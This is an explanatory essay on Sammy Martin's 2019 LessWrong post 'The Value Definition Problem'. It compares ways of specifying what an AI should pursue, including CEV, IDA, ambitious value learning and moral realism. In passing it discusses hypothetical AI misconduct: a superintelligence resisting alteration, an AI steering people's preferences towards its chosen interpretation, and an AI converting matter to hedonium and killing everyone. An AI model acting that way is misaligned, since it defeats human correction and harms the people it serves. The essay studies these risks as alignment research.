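# Sammy Martin's "The Value Definition Problem"

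## What is the Value Definition Problem?

The Value Definition Problem (VDP) is Sammy Martin's name for the question of what designers should try to make an AI pursue. Martin, who writes as SDM, discusses it in "The Value Definition Problem", an essay published on 18 November 2019 on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI alignment. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, and most work in the field is about how to do this rather than what the AI should pursue.

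The essay grew out of conversations at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which gave free or cheap board to people working on charitable and research projects. They discussed several well-known plans for "solving" alignment. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Another was Paul Christiano's plan to repeatedly train an AI to imitate a human who is helped by copies of the previous AI. Martin found that such plans mixed technical and ethical claims, and that their proponents were often answering different questions. In a later comment, Martin gave a simpler motive, which was to make readers notice that people will probably have to do some of the philosophical work themselves. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, had already argued much the same.

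### Value loading and intent alignment

The essay takes some of its vocabulary from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The value loading problem is the technical problem of getting an AI to pursue a chosen value. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer who wants an AI to promote it must define it, ultimately in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, shows how quickly this becomes unmanageable even for a goal as simple as making paperclips. The programmer would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts even though it could never hold paper. A programmer can settle some of these questions in advance, but many will remain. Teaching the AI the value instead is hard to time. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 20* quote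 Bostrom's point that an unintelligent agent may be unable to represent any humanly meaningful value, while a superintelligent one may resist being altered.

Christiano calls an AI intent-aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails through ignorance or clumsiness. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, compared this with an older way of dividing the work, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want and then find out how to obtain it. Christiano instead separates motivation from competence, and Shah preferred this division partly because it isolates the urgent difficulty, motivation, in a single subproblem. Martin's question makes definition part of the problem again, because designers working on an AI's motivation still have to decide what it should be motivated towards.

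That decision draws on both normative ethics and metaethics. Normative ethics concerns which actions and outcomes are right or good. Metaethics concerns what such judgements are about, such as whether there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion or only the attitudes of the people who judge.

### Bostrom's question and Martin's objection

Bostrom invited readers to suppose that designers could install any final value whatever in an AI, and asked which one they should choose. The supposition puts value loading to one side so that the choice of value can stand alone. (Martin cites chapter 14 of the book; the discussion is in chapter 13, the chapter that the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* lists for it.)

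Martin objects that supposing designers could install anything makes the question too easy. They could just install "do what I mean" or "be nice", and an AI that succeeded in doing what they meant would be aligned. This answer is correct but unhelpful, because it moves all the difficulty into value loading, where somebody must still specify what "do what I mean" involves.

Bostrom had seen that such answers were useless and dismissed them, as Martin acknowledges. In *Superintelligence 24*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2015) asked whether a lofty wish for all beings to thrive, followed by "Do what I mean", differs substantially from "Do what I want". It is hard to see how it could, since the last instruction overrides everything before it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, similarly warns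 anyone who would simply tell an AI to compute what is right that "you need to put an actual computable question in there, not a word". Martin's own contribution is to rewrite the question so that empty answers no longer count as good ones.

### The conditional question

Martin restated the new version in a comment under the essay, replying to Gordon Worley, another writer on alignment. "Given that we are trying to solve the Intent Alignment problem for our AI", Martin asked, "what should we aim to get our AI to want/target/decide/do" in order "to have the best chance of a positive outcome"?

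The condition means that Martin's designers choose a value while the engineering is still under way, rather than afterwards as Bostrom's do, so their choice can make the engineering easier or harder. An answer, which Martin calls a value definition, is still an informal statement of what the AI is meant to pursue, but it should give some direction to technical design. An intent-aligned AI that tries to follow it also has to succeed in doing so, with results that are good for people.

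Worley had offered a more formal specification of the alignment problem. Put informally, an AI must learn a human's values, and the human must know enough about the AI to believe that it shares them. Martin's wording includes nothing like the second condition, which concerns the human's grounds for trust. Martin described the VDP as a deliberately vaguer and broader question about what the research programme should aim at, and as mostly a question of axiology, the theory of what is valuable. Martin also conceded that Worley's account of alignment suited the VDP better than Christiano's did. The trust condition affects how much people must define in advance. Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* argues that people cannot safely leave an AI to discover the structure of human values, because they would need to understand that structure well enough to check the result.

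The meaning of the question depends on its exact wording, which Shah and Martin disagreed about. In a draft summary for his newsletter, Shah phrased the question as what our AI system should try to do. To Martin, this sounded as though the AI already existed and its owners were deciding how to use it, whereas the VDP is about which value definition people should be building an AI to pursue. Martin proposed "what should we try to get our AI system to do". Shah hadn't intended that implication and agreed to add the missing words, but he preferred a different order: "what should we get our AI system to try to do". Comparing his version with Martin's, he wrote, "The former is intent alignment, the latter is not".

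Shah's version concerns what the AI is trying to do, and so its motives. Martin's concerns what the designers are trying to get the AI to actually do, which also depends on the AI's competence. An AI that tries to cure a disease and fails satisfies Shah's wording but not Martin's. The phrase "want/target/decide/do" in the official statement covers both readings, since wanting is a motive and doing is conduct. Shah's wording fits the condition about intent alignment better. It also separates what the AI is trying to do from what it is able to do, a distinction Martin needs in order to judge value definitions at all.

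### Three tests of a value definition

Martin judges a value definition by how hard it makes intent alignment, how capable the AI must be to follow it, and how good the outcome would be if the AI succeeded. Martin considers the outcome most important and regards the other two as technical matters that researchers understand poorly. Martin reads Bostrom as focusing almost entirely on the outcome.

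Martin draws on Armstrong to argue that the outcome test is not redundant, even though any definition meant to capture human values would, if it worked, give the AI human values. Different interpretations of what people value agree fairly well in ordinary life but diverge in extreme circumstances, and a person's real preferences are sometimes unclear. One therefore needs a theory of what human values are before one can say that a method has captured them.

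"Do what I mean" does very well on outcome, at least when the speaker meant something definite and sensible. It does badly on alignment because it gives engineers no indication of what to build or measure. It also requires a capability close to mind-reading, and Martin says such definitions call for powers that "seem magical".

One of the more concrete definitions in the essay has the AI learn a model of the current preferences of every living person and then maximise their total satisfaction, as total preference utilitarianism directs. Engineers could start on this because they know roughly what data they would want and what the model should predict, and they have a rule for adding up the results. It is still a dangerous target. The philosopher Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that an AI will probably optimise some proxy for what people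 care about, and that even if the proxy is almost right, the state of the world that scores highest on it could be disastrous. Predicting the preferences of billions of people is a huge task, but a less capable AI would at least return a rough estimate.

This definition runs into trouble on the outcome test because the result depends entirely on the moral theory the designers fixed beforehand. Total utilitarianism leads to the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some vastly larger population whose lives are barely worth living counts as better. Martin observes that designers would need to resolve all such paradoxes and have very high confidence in their theory before building on it. The learned model does best on the two technical tests, where "do what I mean" is weakest, and worst on outcome. Martin does not weight the tests against one another, so a reader can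 see each definition's drawbacks but cannot calculate which definition is better.

### Does the case against "do what I mean" hold?

Martin argues that the conditional question excludes "do what I mean" for two reasons. First, an intent-aligned AI may not be capable enough to work out what its operators mean in all circumstances. Second, in extreme cases the operators themselves do not know what they mean, so there is no answer for the AI to find.

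Limited capability is a much weaker reason to rule the definition out than it was in 2019, at least for everyday requests. People now describe a program to a language model in loose English, and the model usually writes the program they had in mind. An AI can understand an intention without adopting it, and Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might know its programmers had meant something else and still pursue the goal they had coded. But that would be a failure of intent alignment, which the VDP assumes designers are already working on.

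Better models do not help when there is no answer. Suppose someone asks an AI to make the future go well, and the AI must choose between a smaller population with long lives and a larger one with shorter lives. The person may never have held a view on this, or may hold several that conflict. A more accurate model of that person would represent this lack of an answer more accurately, but would not supply one. Greater capability can even make the problem worse, because an AI powerful enough to influence what people want could act on any of several interpretations and then lead people to favor the one it chose.

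Petersen's paper provides a basis for a reply. He draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making an overly abstract end more specific, and argues that an AI could learn its final goals this way. The AI would judge possible goals by their overall coherence with each other and with its beliefs. This standard is substantive enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they spend years finding out what they really want. On this view, an instruction such as "be nice" need not be empty, because a capable reasoner could gradually make it more specific.

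Coherence may leave too much open. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering, and grants that the exact nature of coherence reasoning is unsettled. Petersen then argues that certain further beliefs, which any superintelligence would hold, suffice to make it ethical. Designers who relied on the method would still have to choose which kind of coherence to build in and whose wishes the AI should make coherent. Those choices would amount to a value definition much more specific than "do what I mean".

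Martin's exclusion therefore seems right for an AI with wide power over the future, but too strong for an assistant with limited tasks, because the assistant can ask its user, who can usually explain what they meant. This mixed verdict is consistent with the framework. Martin states that a good answer to the VDP depends on what the AI can discover about what people want, so the best answer may change as AI systems improve.

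### Ethics and engineering

Martin admits that the VDP does not precisely separate the technical issues from the ethical ones, and sees it as an advantage that the question brings them closer together. Gabriel, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, reached a similar position in 2020, although he does distinguish the two. In his account, the technical part of alignment is how to encode values in an AI so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative part is which values, if any, to encode. He then argues that the two parts depend on each other.

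Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later. The thesis is close to Bostrom's supposition, except that it is held as a forecast. Gabriel's doubt comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This structure resembles utilitarianism, which directs people to maximise the good. It fits less well with rights, which rule out certain acts however much good they would do, and even less well with Kantian theories, which require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test it. The methods that engineers choose may therefore favour some moralities over others. Gabriel says only that this "seems possible", which is suitably cautious because his argument rests on a structural resemblance and has no experimental support.

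The technical problem also depends on the moral one. Some engineers hope to avoid choosing moral principles by having an AI learn from examples of good conduct. Gabriel replies that someone must still decide who the moral expert is, or whether the data should include the behaviour of plainly unethical people. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for his newsletter, reported the argument for interdependence without disputing it. He added that he thought the technical problem was more urgent, a position he called controversial.

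Martin's formula is also vague about disagreement between people. It refers to what "we" should aim to get "our AI" to pursue, as though everyone concerned agreed. Gabriel sees their disagreement as the central difficulty, and argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. None of Martin's three tests measures fairness directly, so a value definition that most of humanity would reject could still pass all of them if whoever applied the outcome test liked the result.

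## Which definitions of value does the post compare?

Martin sorts value definitions by normative directness, meaning how much of the content of value people fix in advance rather than leave for the AI to work out. The idea comes from Bostrom's distinction between direct normativity, where people write the values down, and indirect normativity, which the EA Forum defines as specifying them by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Martin treats directness as a scale that runs from a formula written by programmers to the instruction "be nice".

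The entries on the scale differ in who or what settles moral disagreements, such as the one between total and average utilitarianism. Suppose an AI must choose between a future of 10 billion people at a welfare level of 10 and a future of 30 billion at a level of 4. The larger population is better under total utilitarianism, because its total welfare is 120 billion rather than 100 billion. The smaller is better under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by welfare per person, because 10 is more than 4.

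### Fixing the moral theory in advance

In the most direct approach, programmers write a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. They assume a moral theory in doing so, and the AI only has to predict consequences and pick the outcome with the highest number. In the population case, the programmers decide the question when they choose whether to divide by the number of people. Martin considers it essentially impossible to write a correct function for a complex task, and points out that engineers already train AI systems on rewards learned from human judgements instead.

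In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explains why a partly correct function is dangerous. He imagines human values as a sum of hundreds of components. If programmers copied only ten of them into an AI, it would disregard the rest, and it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Likewise, a formula that measured welfare accurately could rank the two populations without including whether anyone in them was free.

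Martin calls the next definition an ambitious learned value function. The AI learns from data how well people's lives are going, or what they prefer, while people fix the theory that tells it how to combine the results. Martin's example is the one described earlier, total preference utilitarianism applied to everyone alive. Its weakness is that it requires confidence in one moral theory. The designers have again chosen between totals and averages, but the outcome now also depends on the AI's measurements. The total rule favors the larger population only if its welfare level is above 3⅓. If the AI estimates the level at 3 instead of 4, the total falls to 90 billion and the AI chooses the smaller population. The same error would not change the choice under the average rule.

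Martin's wording doesn't make clear whether the total includes people who do not exist yet. In the entry, the AI learns the preferences of living people and aggregates "for all existing humans", but most of the 30 billion do not exist yet. Martin also calls the total "impersonal", which would normally mean that it counts everyone who would exist in each future. If only living people count, the AI should instead estimate how satisfied they would be with each future, and the extra 20 billion matter only if living people care about them. Designers would have to decide who counts before they knew whether 100 and 120 billion were the right numbers to compare.

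### What ambitious value learning means elsewhere

Other writers use the term "ambitious value learning" without tying it to a fixed moral theory. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah defines it as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function for an AI to maximise. The aim is to capture what people care about well enough that the AI can improve the world more than they could themselves. Shah is asking only whether this could define good behaviour in principle, so he allows unlimited computing power and data, which could include what a person would do in a simulated environment with false memories.

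In this version, nobody gives the AI a rule for adding up welfare, so it has to learn population ethics too. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano lists population ethics among the unfamiliar questions to which the AI would have to extend a person's preferences. The AI would have little evidence, since nobody has ever chosen between 10 billion people and 30 billion. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem: people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI must predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that human values have a rational structure, which would let an AI infer some of them from others. It might then learn something about a person's preferences on population size from their views on having children.

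People would still have to build in a normative assumption. Christiano imagines giving an AI a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. A perfect model of that table would let the AI imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the AI must know which actions were mistakes, and it cannot learn this by predicting behaviour more accurately. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, likewise argue that separating preferences from irrationality takes normative assumptions that observation cannot provide. Suppose someone campaigns for a larger population but chooses not to have children. Depending on its model of human error, an AI could interpret the campaigning as posturing or the childlessness as weakness of will, and so reach opposite answers in the population case.

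Martin is therefore right that people must fix something normative in advance. For Shah and Christiano, this is a theory of human error, while for Martin it is a theory of how to weigh people's interests. Martin needs the extra theory because the entry covers all living people, whereas Christiano describes learning what one user wants. Martin's version is thus a special case of ambitious value learning, and is more direct than the general idea.

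### Preferences that survive amplification

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) was Christiano's scheme for training a very capable AI without first writing down a goal for it. Engineers train an AI to imitate a person. In the amplification step, the person works on harder questions with copies of that AI as assistants, dividing each question into parts and combining the answers. In the distillation step, engineers train a new AI to imitate the person and assistants together, and copies of the new AI become the assistants in the next round.

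Martin treats this as a value definition in which value is the human preferences that remain after many such rounds. People choose the procedure and the person, and the AI adopts whatever preferences result. If asked about the two populations, the person might have one assistant describe a life at welfare level 4, have another review the arguments about creating happy people, and then weigh the replies. No formula defines a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the person combines the replies, so a different person could reach a different verdict.

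Martin worries that apparently technical details amount to moral choices. An IDA system might model a person's full preferences or only the instructions that a supervisor giving coarse feedback would probably issue, and the results could be very different. Martin adds that researchers do not know how durable human preferences are, so they can only hope that the morally relevant ones survive. By December 2021, when the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano had moved on from the scheme and left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, where he worked on getting AI systems to report what they know.

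### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) leaves more for the AI to work out. Yudkowsky bases it on the difference between what people decide and what they would want if they were better informed. For example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Under CEV, an AI would model everyone's mind and predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agree.

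A predicted wish can be unreliable in several ways. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when the prediction is uncertain and "muddle" when the person's wishes contradict one another. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer towards a particular future. If the predictions are too chaotic, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down instead of guessing.

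In the population case, the AI would predict what people alive today would conclude after this idealised development. If they strongly agreed on the larger population, the AI could steer towards it. If half of them came to believe firmly in totals and half in averages, it would leave the choice open. The extra 20 billion would have no say of their own, because Yudkowsky's programmers base the procedure on the people who exist when it starts.

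Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules about agreement. He had come to see CEV as only an initial procedure for determining what humanity would prefer to run in its place. CEV might therefore not include the rules, and the population question could be decided by a legislature or some other system that nobody has yet described. This supports Martin's complaint that CEV names an endpoint that the AI is supposed to predict "somehow".

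### Christiano's indirect normativity

Martin puts CEV alongside an older proposal of Christiano's, because both define value as the result of an idealised process with as many free parameters as possible. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to specify such a goal precisely. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the basic idea, in which the utility U of a possible world w is:

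U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

The formal version replaces "idealised process" with a definite hypothetical, in which a person modelled from brain data is in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power. In the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explained that the person could create pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues before deciding what should be done. The process then outputs a number, which the real-world AI tries to maximise. The AI only has to reason about what the simulation would output, not run it. One person's verdict after reflection would thus settle the population case, whereas CEV looks for agreement among everyone alive.

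Commenters asked whether the person's values would stay the same. One suggested the person might go mad or put off the task forever. Christiano conceded that values could shift, and gave the example of someone who realises they are in a hypothetical situation and changes their mind about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

A more technical objection was that the AI might learn nothing from so abstract a goal. Christiano had argued that an AI able to reason as well as people do would at least know that torture scores badly. A critic proposed replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which only an infeasibly long search could recover the original. The definition would still pick out the same person, but the AI could not infer from it alone that the person opposes torture, so a goal can be precise and still give an AI no usable guidance. Christiano had described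 his formalisation only as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, not as an adequate solution. He later reworked it to depend on predictions about people living in the real world.

### Moral truth, and being nice

The next definition, "Moral Realism", has the AI determine the correct moral theory and act on it. People specify only that it should follow the moral truth. If total utilitarianism is correct, the AI chooses the larger population, even if everyone alive would still object after ideal reflection. Martin expresses doubt about this definition in the aside "whatever that means". If there are no moral facts, there is no correct theory for the AI to find.

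Even if such facts exist, the AI needs some way to recognise them. A participant in Katja Grace's reading group observed that philosophers usually test a moral theory by checking whether it has repugnant conclusions. An AI without humanity's evolutionary history might lack the reactions this test relies on. Designers could supply those reactions, but they would then have to specify much more in advance than the entry suggests.

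In practice, this definition may not differ much from CEV. Yudkowsky argues that if a moral argument would convince every human who heard it with an open mind, its conclusion would be part of CEV anyway. The two definitions differ only on moral truths that people would reject even after ideal reflection.

Martin regards the last two definitions, "do what I mean" and "be nice", as effectively meaningless. "Do what I mean" gives no guidance on population if the speaker has no view on it, and "be nice" doesn't determine whether creating 20 billion more people is a kindness to anyone.

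### Does one scale fit?

Martin worked from alignment writer Issa Rice's list of ways to discover people's "actual preferences". Rice compared the methods on several properties rather than ranking them, though he was unsure how cleanly the properties could be separated. The table gives Rice's assessments of three methods, in Martin's order from most to least direct.

| Method | Does the process resemble human thought? | Is the output explicit? | Can humans understand the output? |
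|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning | No | Yes | Maybe |
| IDA by imitation | No | Depends on the question | No |
| CEV | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Explicitness and understandability do not rise or fall steadily along Martin's scale. This is a drawback, because both help people inspect an answer before an AI acts on it. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to review the outcome CEV predicted and approve or veto it. A judge would barely change how much people fix in advance, but would change who has the final word on the two populations.

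The directness scale also leaves out one of Rice's simplest options, in which people sit down and think for a long time. It compares what people decide now with what an AI decides later, so it misses what people themselves might decide later.

"Be nice" does not belong on the scale. Martin's lower end mixes handing over moral reasoning with failing to say what is wanted. These are different, since Christiano's formalisation leaves almost all the moral reasoning to a hypothetical process but describes that process precisely. "Be nice" describes no process. Someone could complete it with a fixed formula for niceness or with an instruction to do what people would call nice on reflection, and the two versions would sit at opposite ends of the scale. Martin partly acknowledges this by putting "methods" in quotation marks for everything beyond CEV, but that is too harsh on the moral realism entry,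 which at least specifies what the AI should look for.

### The gap in the middle

Martin notices a large gap on the scale between ambitious value learning and the next entry, IDA. Ambitious value learning, as Martin describes it, fixes an entire moral theory, while IDA assumes nothing about the content of people's values and restricts only their form. Martin concludes there must be many unconsidered definitions that defer to the AI "not whenever possible but only sometimes".

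The essay suggests two ways to fill this gap. Designers could let the AI choose between moral frameworks as well as learn people's preferences, or they could use an indirect method such as IDA and build in their own judgements about which preferences are genuine values. For instance, they might forbid any future with an average welfare below 5 and leave other population questions to the AI. This would rule out the population of 30 billion. Martin later tried to fill the gap with a proposal called the coherent extrapolated framework.

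But the gap is narrower than it looks, partly because of how Martin describes ambitious value learning. On Shah's definition, people specify a model of human error and the AI learns the rest, which already puts the method well inside the gap. Martin also cites Christiano's remark that most practitioners do not see the problem "even as a long-term research goal", and applies it to methods like CEV, but in the Arbital essay the remark is about ambitious value learning. Christiano's category therefore includes the kind of extrapolation that Martin places on the far side of the gap.

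Some people had also suggested partial deference before Martin wrote. In his essay, Christiano proposes that an AI learn a person's immediate aims and use them to correct errors in that person's deliberation. The conclusions of that deliberation would then define what is valuable. In a comment on Shah's post, Wei Dai suggested that an AI first learn how someone wants to live while working out their values, and then learn their full values only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this assumes people are not mistaken about how they want their lives to go, and Dai agreed that he almost certainly was mistaken about it. Both proposals are only a few sentences long, so people had explored the middle of the scale only briefly by 2019.

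## How much of the moral reasoning should be left to the AI?

Martin offers four considerations for deciding how direct a value definition should be. Epistemic deference favours leaving more of the moral reasoning to the AI, while well-definedness and divergence favour leaving less. Conservatism can favour either, depending on what else one believes.

### Deferring to the better judge

Bostrom argues that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs. The EA Forum lists this as the *Principle of epistemic deference*. Martin adds that programmers can get wrong anything they fix in advance, so a less direct definition leaves fewer chances for error if the AI is intent-aligned and capable. Martin thinks this rules out a handwritten utility function, since programmers would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in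 it.

The argument assumes that the AI is a better judge of ethics, not just of physics or engineering. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains why this skill would be hard to train. Experts disagree about how to respond to arguments that use the evolutionary origins of moral beliefs to cast doubt on them, so there is no uncontroversial set of answers for an AI to learn from. Dividing the work among many copies of an AI, as IDA does, may not help, because the philosophical issues are too interconnected to settle one at a time. The same difficulty would arise with any moral question on which experts disagree.

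### What engineers can build

Martin's main reason for using a more direct definition of values is that it is better specified. Indirect definitions require a more capable AI and give engineers less idea of what to build. A definition that engineers cannot turn into a procedure is useless, however good its outcome would have been. Engineers can write down a utility function today, but coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is still under-defined.

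But clarity is an advantage only among definitions that are roughly right, since a definition can be clear and still wrong, as a handwritten utility function would be. Clarity is also a weaker reason for preferring direct definitions than it seems, because Christiano's formalisation was both precise and very indirect.

### Bostrom's galaxy

A more direct definition gives programmers more control over the future. Martin discusses this under the heading of conservatism and says it could be good or bad, depending on one's ethics and the politics of the time. This control therefore favors a direct definition only if there is some reason to protect people's present wishes from the AI's conclusions.

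Bostrom gives an example in a passage that Katja Grace reproduces. Suppose an AI told to do what is morally right concludes that it should produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. It might convert all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", which would run computations that generate pleasure. Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to do this, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. (Martin describes the exception as Earth alone.)

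Bostrom thinks someone could prefer this compromise and still place great weight on morality. The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees. He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, since the same thing happens in the other galaxies either way. The Milky Way might contain 10²⁴ thriving beings under the compromise and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones without it.

Häggström's argument is hard to answer if the AI's moral theory is certainly true. But one participant in Grace's reading group defended the compromise partly by arguing that people might still be uncertain after the AI had finished reasoning. In that case, the preserve would give up about one part in a hundred billion of the pleasure to protect everything else people value if the theory is false. This would not work if a plausible theory condemned the preserve itself. Another participant noted that a civilisation devoted to noble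 struggle might contain more suffering than happiness, which some utilitarians would consider bad wherever it existed.

### Moral facts that only some minds can find

Deference also assumes that there is something for the AI to be right about, which is a metaethical question. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai describes positions ranging from the view that most intelligent beings discover the same facts about what to value, to the view that there are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational. Martin uses two of the positions in between.

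In one scenario Martin considers, there are facts about what everyone should value. Most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover these facts and be motivated by them, but this part does not fully control their actions. Martin then supposes that a mind needs a very specific structure to discover and be motivated by these facts. An AI could be far more intelligent than any human and still lack that structure, so deferring to it might mean that nobody ever acts on the moral truth. Designers would therefore have a reason to restrict what the AI values.

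Martin's argument needs a stronger premise than Dai provides. Dai says that *most* intelligent beings have the relevant part of the mind, but Martin's argument requires that an AI would probably lack it. Martin also combines two problems that have different solutions. If an AI can discover moral facts but is not moved by them, designers can make following them its goal, as Martin's "Moral Realism" definition does, and still leave all the reasoning to the AI. If it cannot discover them, the same instruction will lead it to a wrong answer, unless designers can supply the moral intuitions it lacks.

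In the other possibility Martin uses, there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, vague intuitions and circular preferences into consistent preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, there is a right way to resolve the circle for that person. An AI that resolved it wrongly would serve values that were not theirs. But an AI might be better than people at finding the right way, so this possibility alone is not a reason to defer less to it.

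Two possibilities that Martin does not use are more troublesome for deference. In both, all people can do is reflect on what they want until they make up their minds. If each person's reflection leads to a stable result, the AI can try to predict it. But if the result depends on the order in which someone encounters the arguments, or on whether they had coffee first, there is no single result to predict, however intelligent the AI is.

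### Why not fix one theory?

If people knew that a moral theory was correct, they could make the AI obey it without having to trust its moral judgement. Martin thinks nobody could ever be confident enough to do this. Designers who used whichever theory they consider most likely would be ignoring how much is at stake if it is wrong.

Suppose the designers face the earlier choice between 10 billion people at a welfare level of 10 and 30 billion at a level of 4, and are 60% confident in total utilitarianism and 40% confident in average utilitarianism. Under a view Dale and Saad describe called My Favorite Theory, the designers would follow the theory they find most credible, total utilitarianism, and choose the larger population. An alternative, meta-decision theory, treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about ordinary facts, so both affect the expected value of each option.

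To apply it, the designers need a common scale. They might measure each loss as a fraction of the best result available under the theory. Choosing the smaller population gives up a sixth of the possible total, while choosing the larger gives up three fifths of the possible average. The expected losses are:

Smaller population: 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.10

Larger population: 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24

The designers should now choose the smaller population, even though they think total utilitarianism is more likely to be true. A different common scale could reverse the result, and Dale and Saad list such comparisons between theories as one of the method's difficulties. So designers who refuse to fix one moral theory must still choose a rule for handling uncertainty, or leave that choice to the AI too.

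### Can an AI learn what human values are?

Armstrong's demand for a theory of human values would leave some of the moral reasoning to people. In a passage Martin quotes, Armstrong says that assessing how rationally people judge the methods for extracting their values is no substitute for such a theory.

He explains part of his reasoning in *Learning values, or defining them?*, which compares two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has a definite answer even if nobody ever finds out. The second is whether Argentina properly beat England at the 1986 World Cup, when Diego Maradona scored one of the goals with his hand and the referee allowed it. Everyone knows the relevant facts, but the second question has no definite answer because it depends on what counts as winning.

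Armstrong thinks that most procedures for "learning" human values are definitions of them, just as a rule for deciding who won defines the winner. Researchers who forget this may respond to a strange result by making the procedure more rational, when they should ask whether it is a good definition. He thinks this applies even if moral realism is true, because nobody has satisfactorily defined the true values that the procedure is meant to find.

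People could supply a definition and still leave most of the work to the AI. In Armstrong's research agenda, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences. People provide the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

Martin's remaining consideration, divergence, also comes from Armstrong. If different methods of extracting preferences produce very different recommendations, designers need a principled way to choose between them. Martin says the choice should be based on what is actually morally valuable, and that a more direct definition lets designers make that judgement themselves. The argument does not apply if the methods agree. It also assumes that designers can recognise what is valuable when the methods fail to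 identify it.

### Could people decide later?

Rohin Shah replied to Martin that the philosophy could wait. He preferred indirect approaches, by which he meant leaving the question to future humans rather than building a particular value-finding mechanism into an AI. Martin answered that handing everything to a simulation of future humans is also a mechanism, with many more degrees of freedom, and that someone would still have to decide how the delegation worked. Shah agreed "in some abstract sense" but thought the decision could be small. People could do nothing and let future humanity decide. They might also expect many ways of delegating to turn out well, and so not worry much about which to use.

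Martin gave an example in which engineers solve intent alignment in a value-neutral way, so that an AI can work out and satisfy the values of most operators. Every human gets such an AI, and scarcity ends. Society then works out what it cares about before anyone optimises for it. The philosophical work still happens, but well after advanced AI arrives.

Martin replied that this world combines direct definitions with an indirect outcome. Each AI pursues one person's values, using something like a learned value function or distilled preferences. But the outcome depends on the compromises that many powerful people make with one another, and Martin took Shah to expect that they would converge on CEV, moral truth or something similar. Martin had not considered worlds with many powerful AIs in the essay, and thought Bostrom had not either.

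Shah's example shows that people could postpone choosing humanity's final values, but not every moral decision. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* considers letting everyone vote on ethics, and asks who counts as a person, which voting system to use, and what to do if people's answers depend on how the question is worded. Giving every human an AI already partly settles who counts, since animals and future generations would not get one.

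Dai is also less confident than Shah about what people would do with the time. He argues that competition for status can push values to extremes. In China, for example, filial piety became so demanding that people were held up as moral examples for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. Dai thinks giving godlike power to people who do not reflect carefully, and whose values drift like this, could be as catastrophic as a takeover by unaligned AI.

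Shah can treat the choice of procedure as minor only if most procedures would lead to similar values. If they would not, Martin's objection matters much more.

### Do idealised values converge?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that they can be relied on to converge. He examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value. A paperclip-making robot might have its goal written in one part of its program, so engineers could make it more intelligent and check that the goal had not changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such part. Their values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits. Idealisation is supposed to produce a consistent set of values from this tangle, so there is no original set to compare with the result.

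Suppose a certain novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it insight afterwards. Should the idealised version of this person have read it? Carlsmith considers letting people's present attitudes decide, but these may conflict or be mistaken. Letting their idealised attitudes decide is circular. That test is also too easy to pass, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips could come to approve of the brainwashing.

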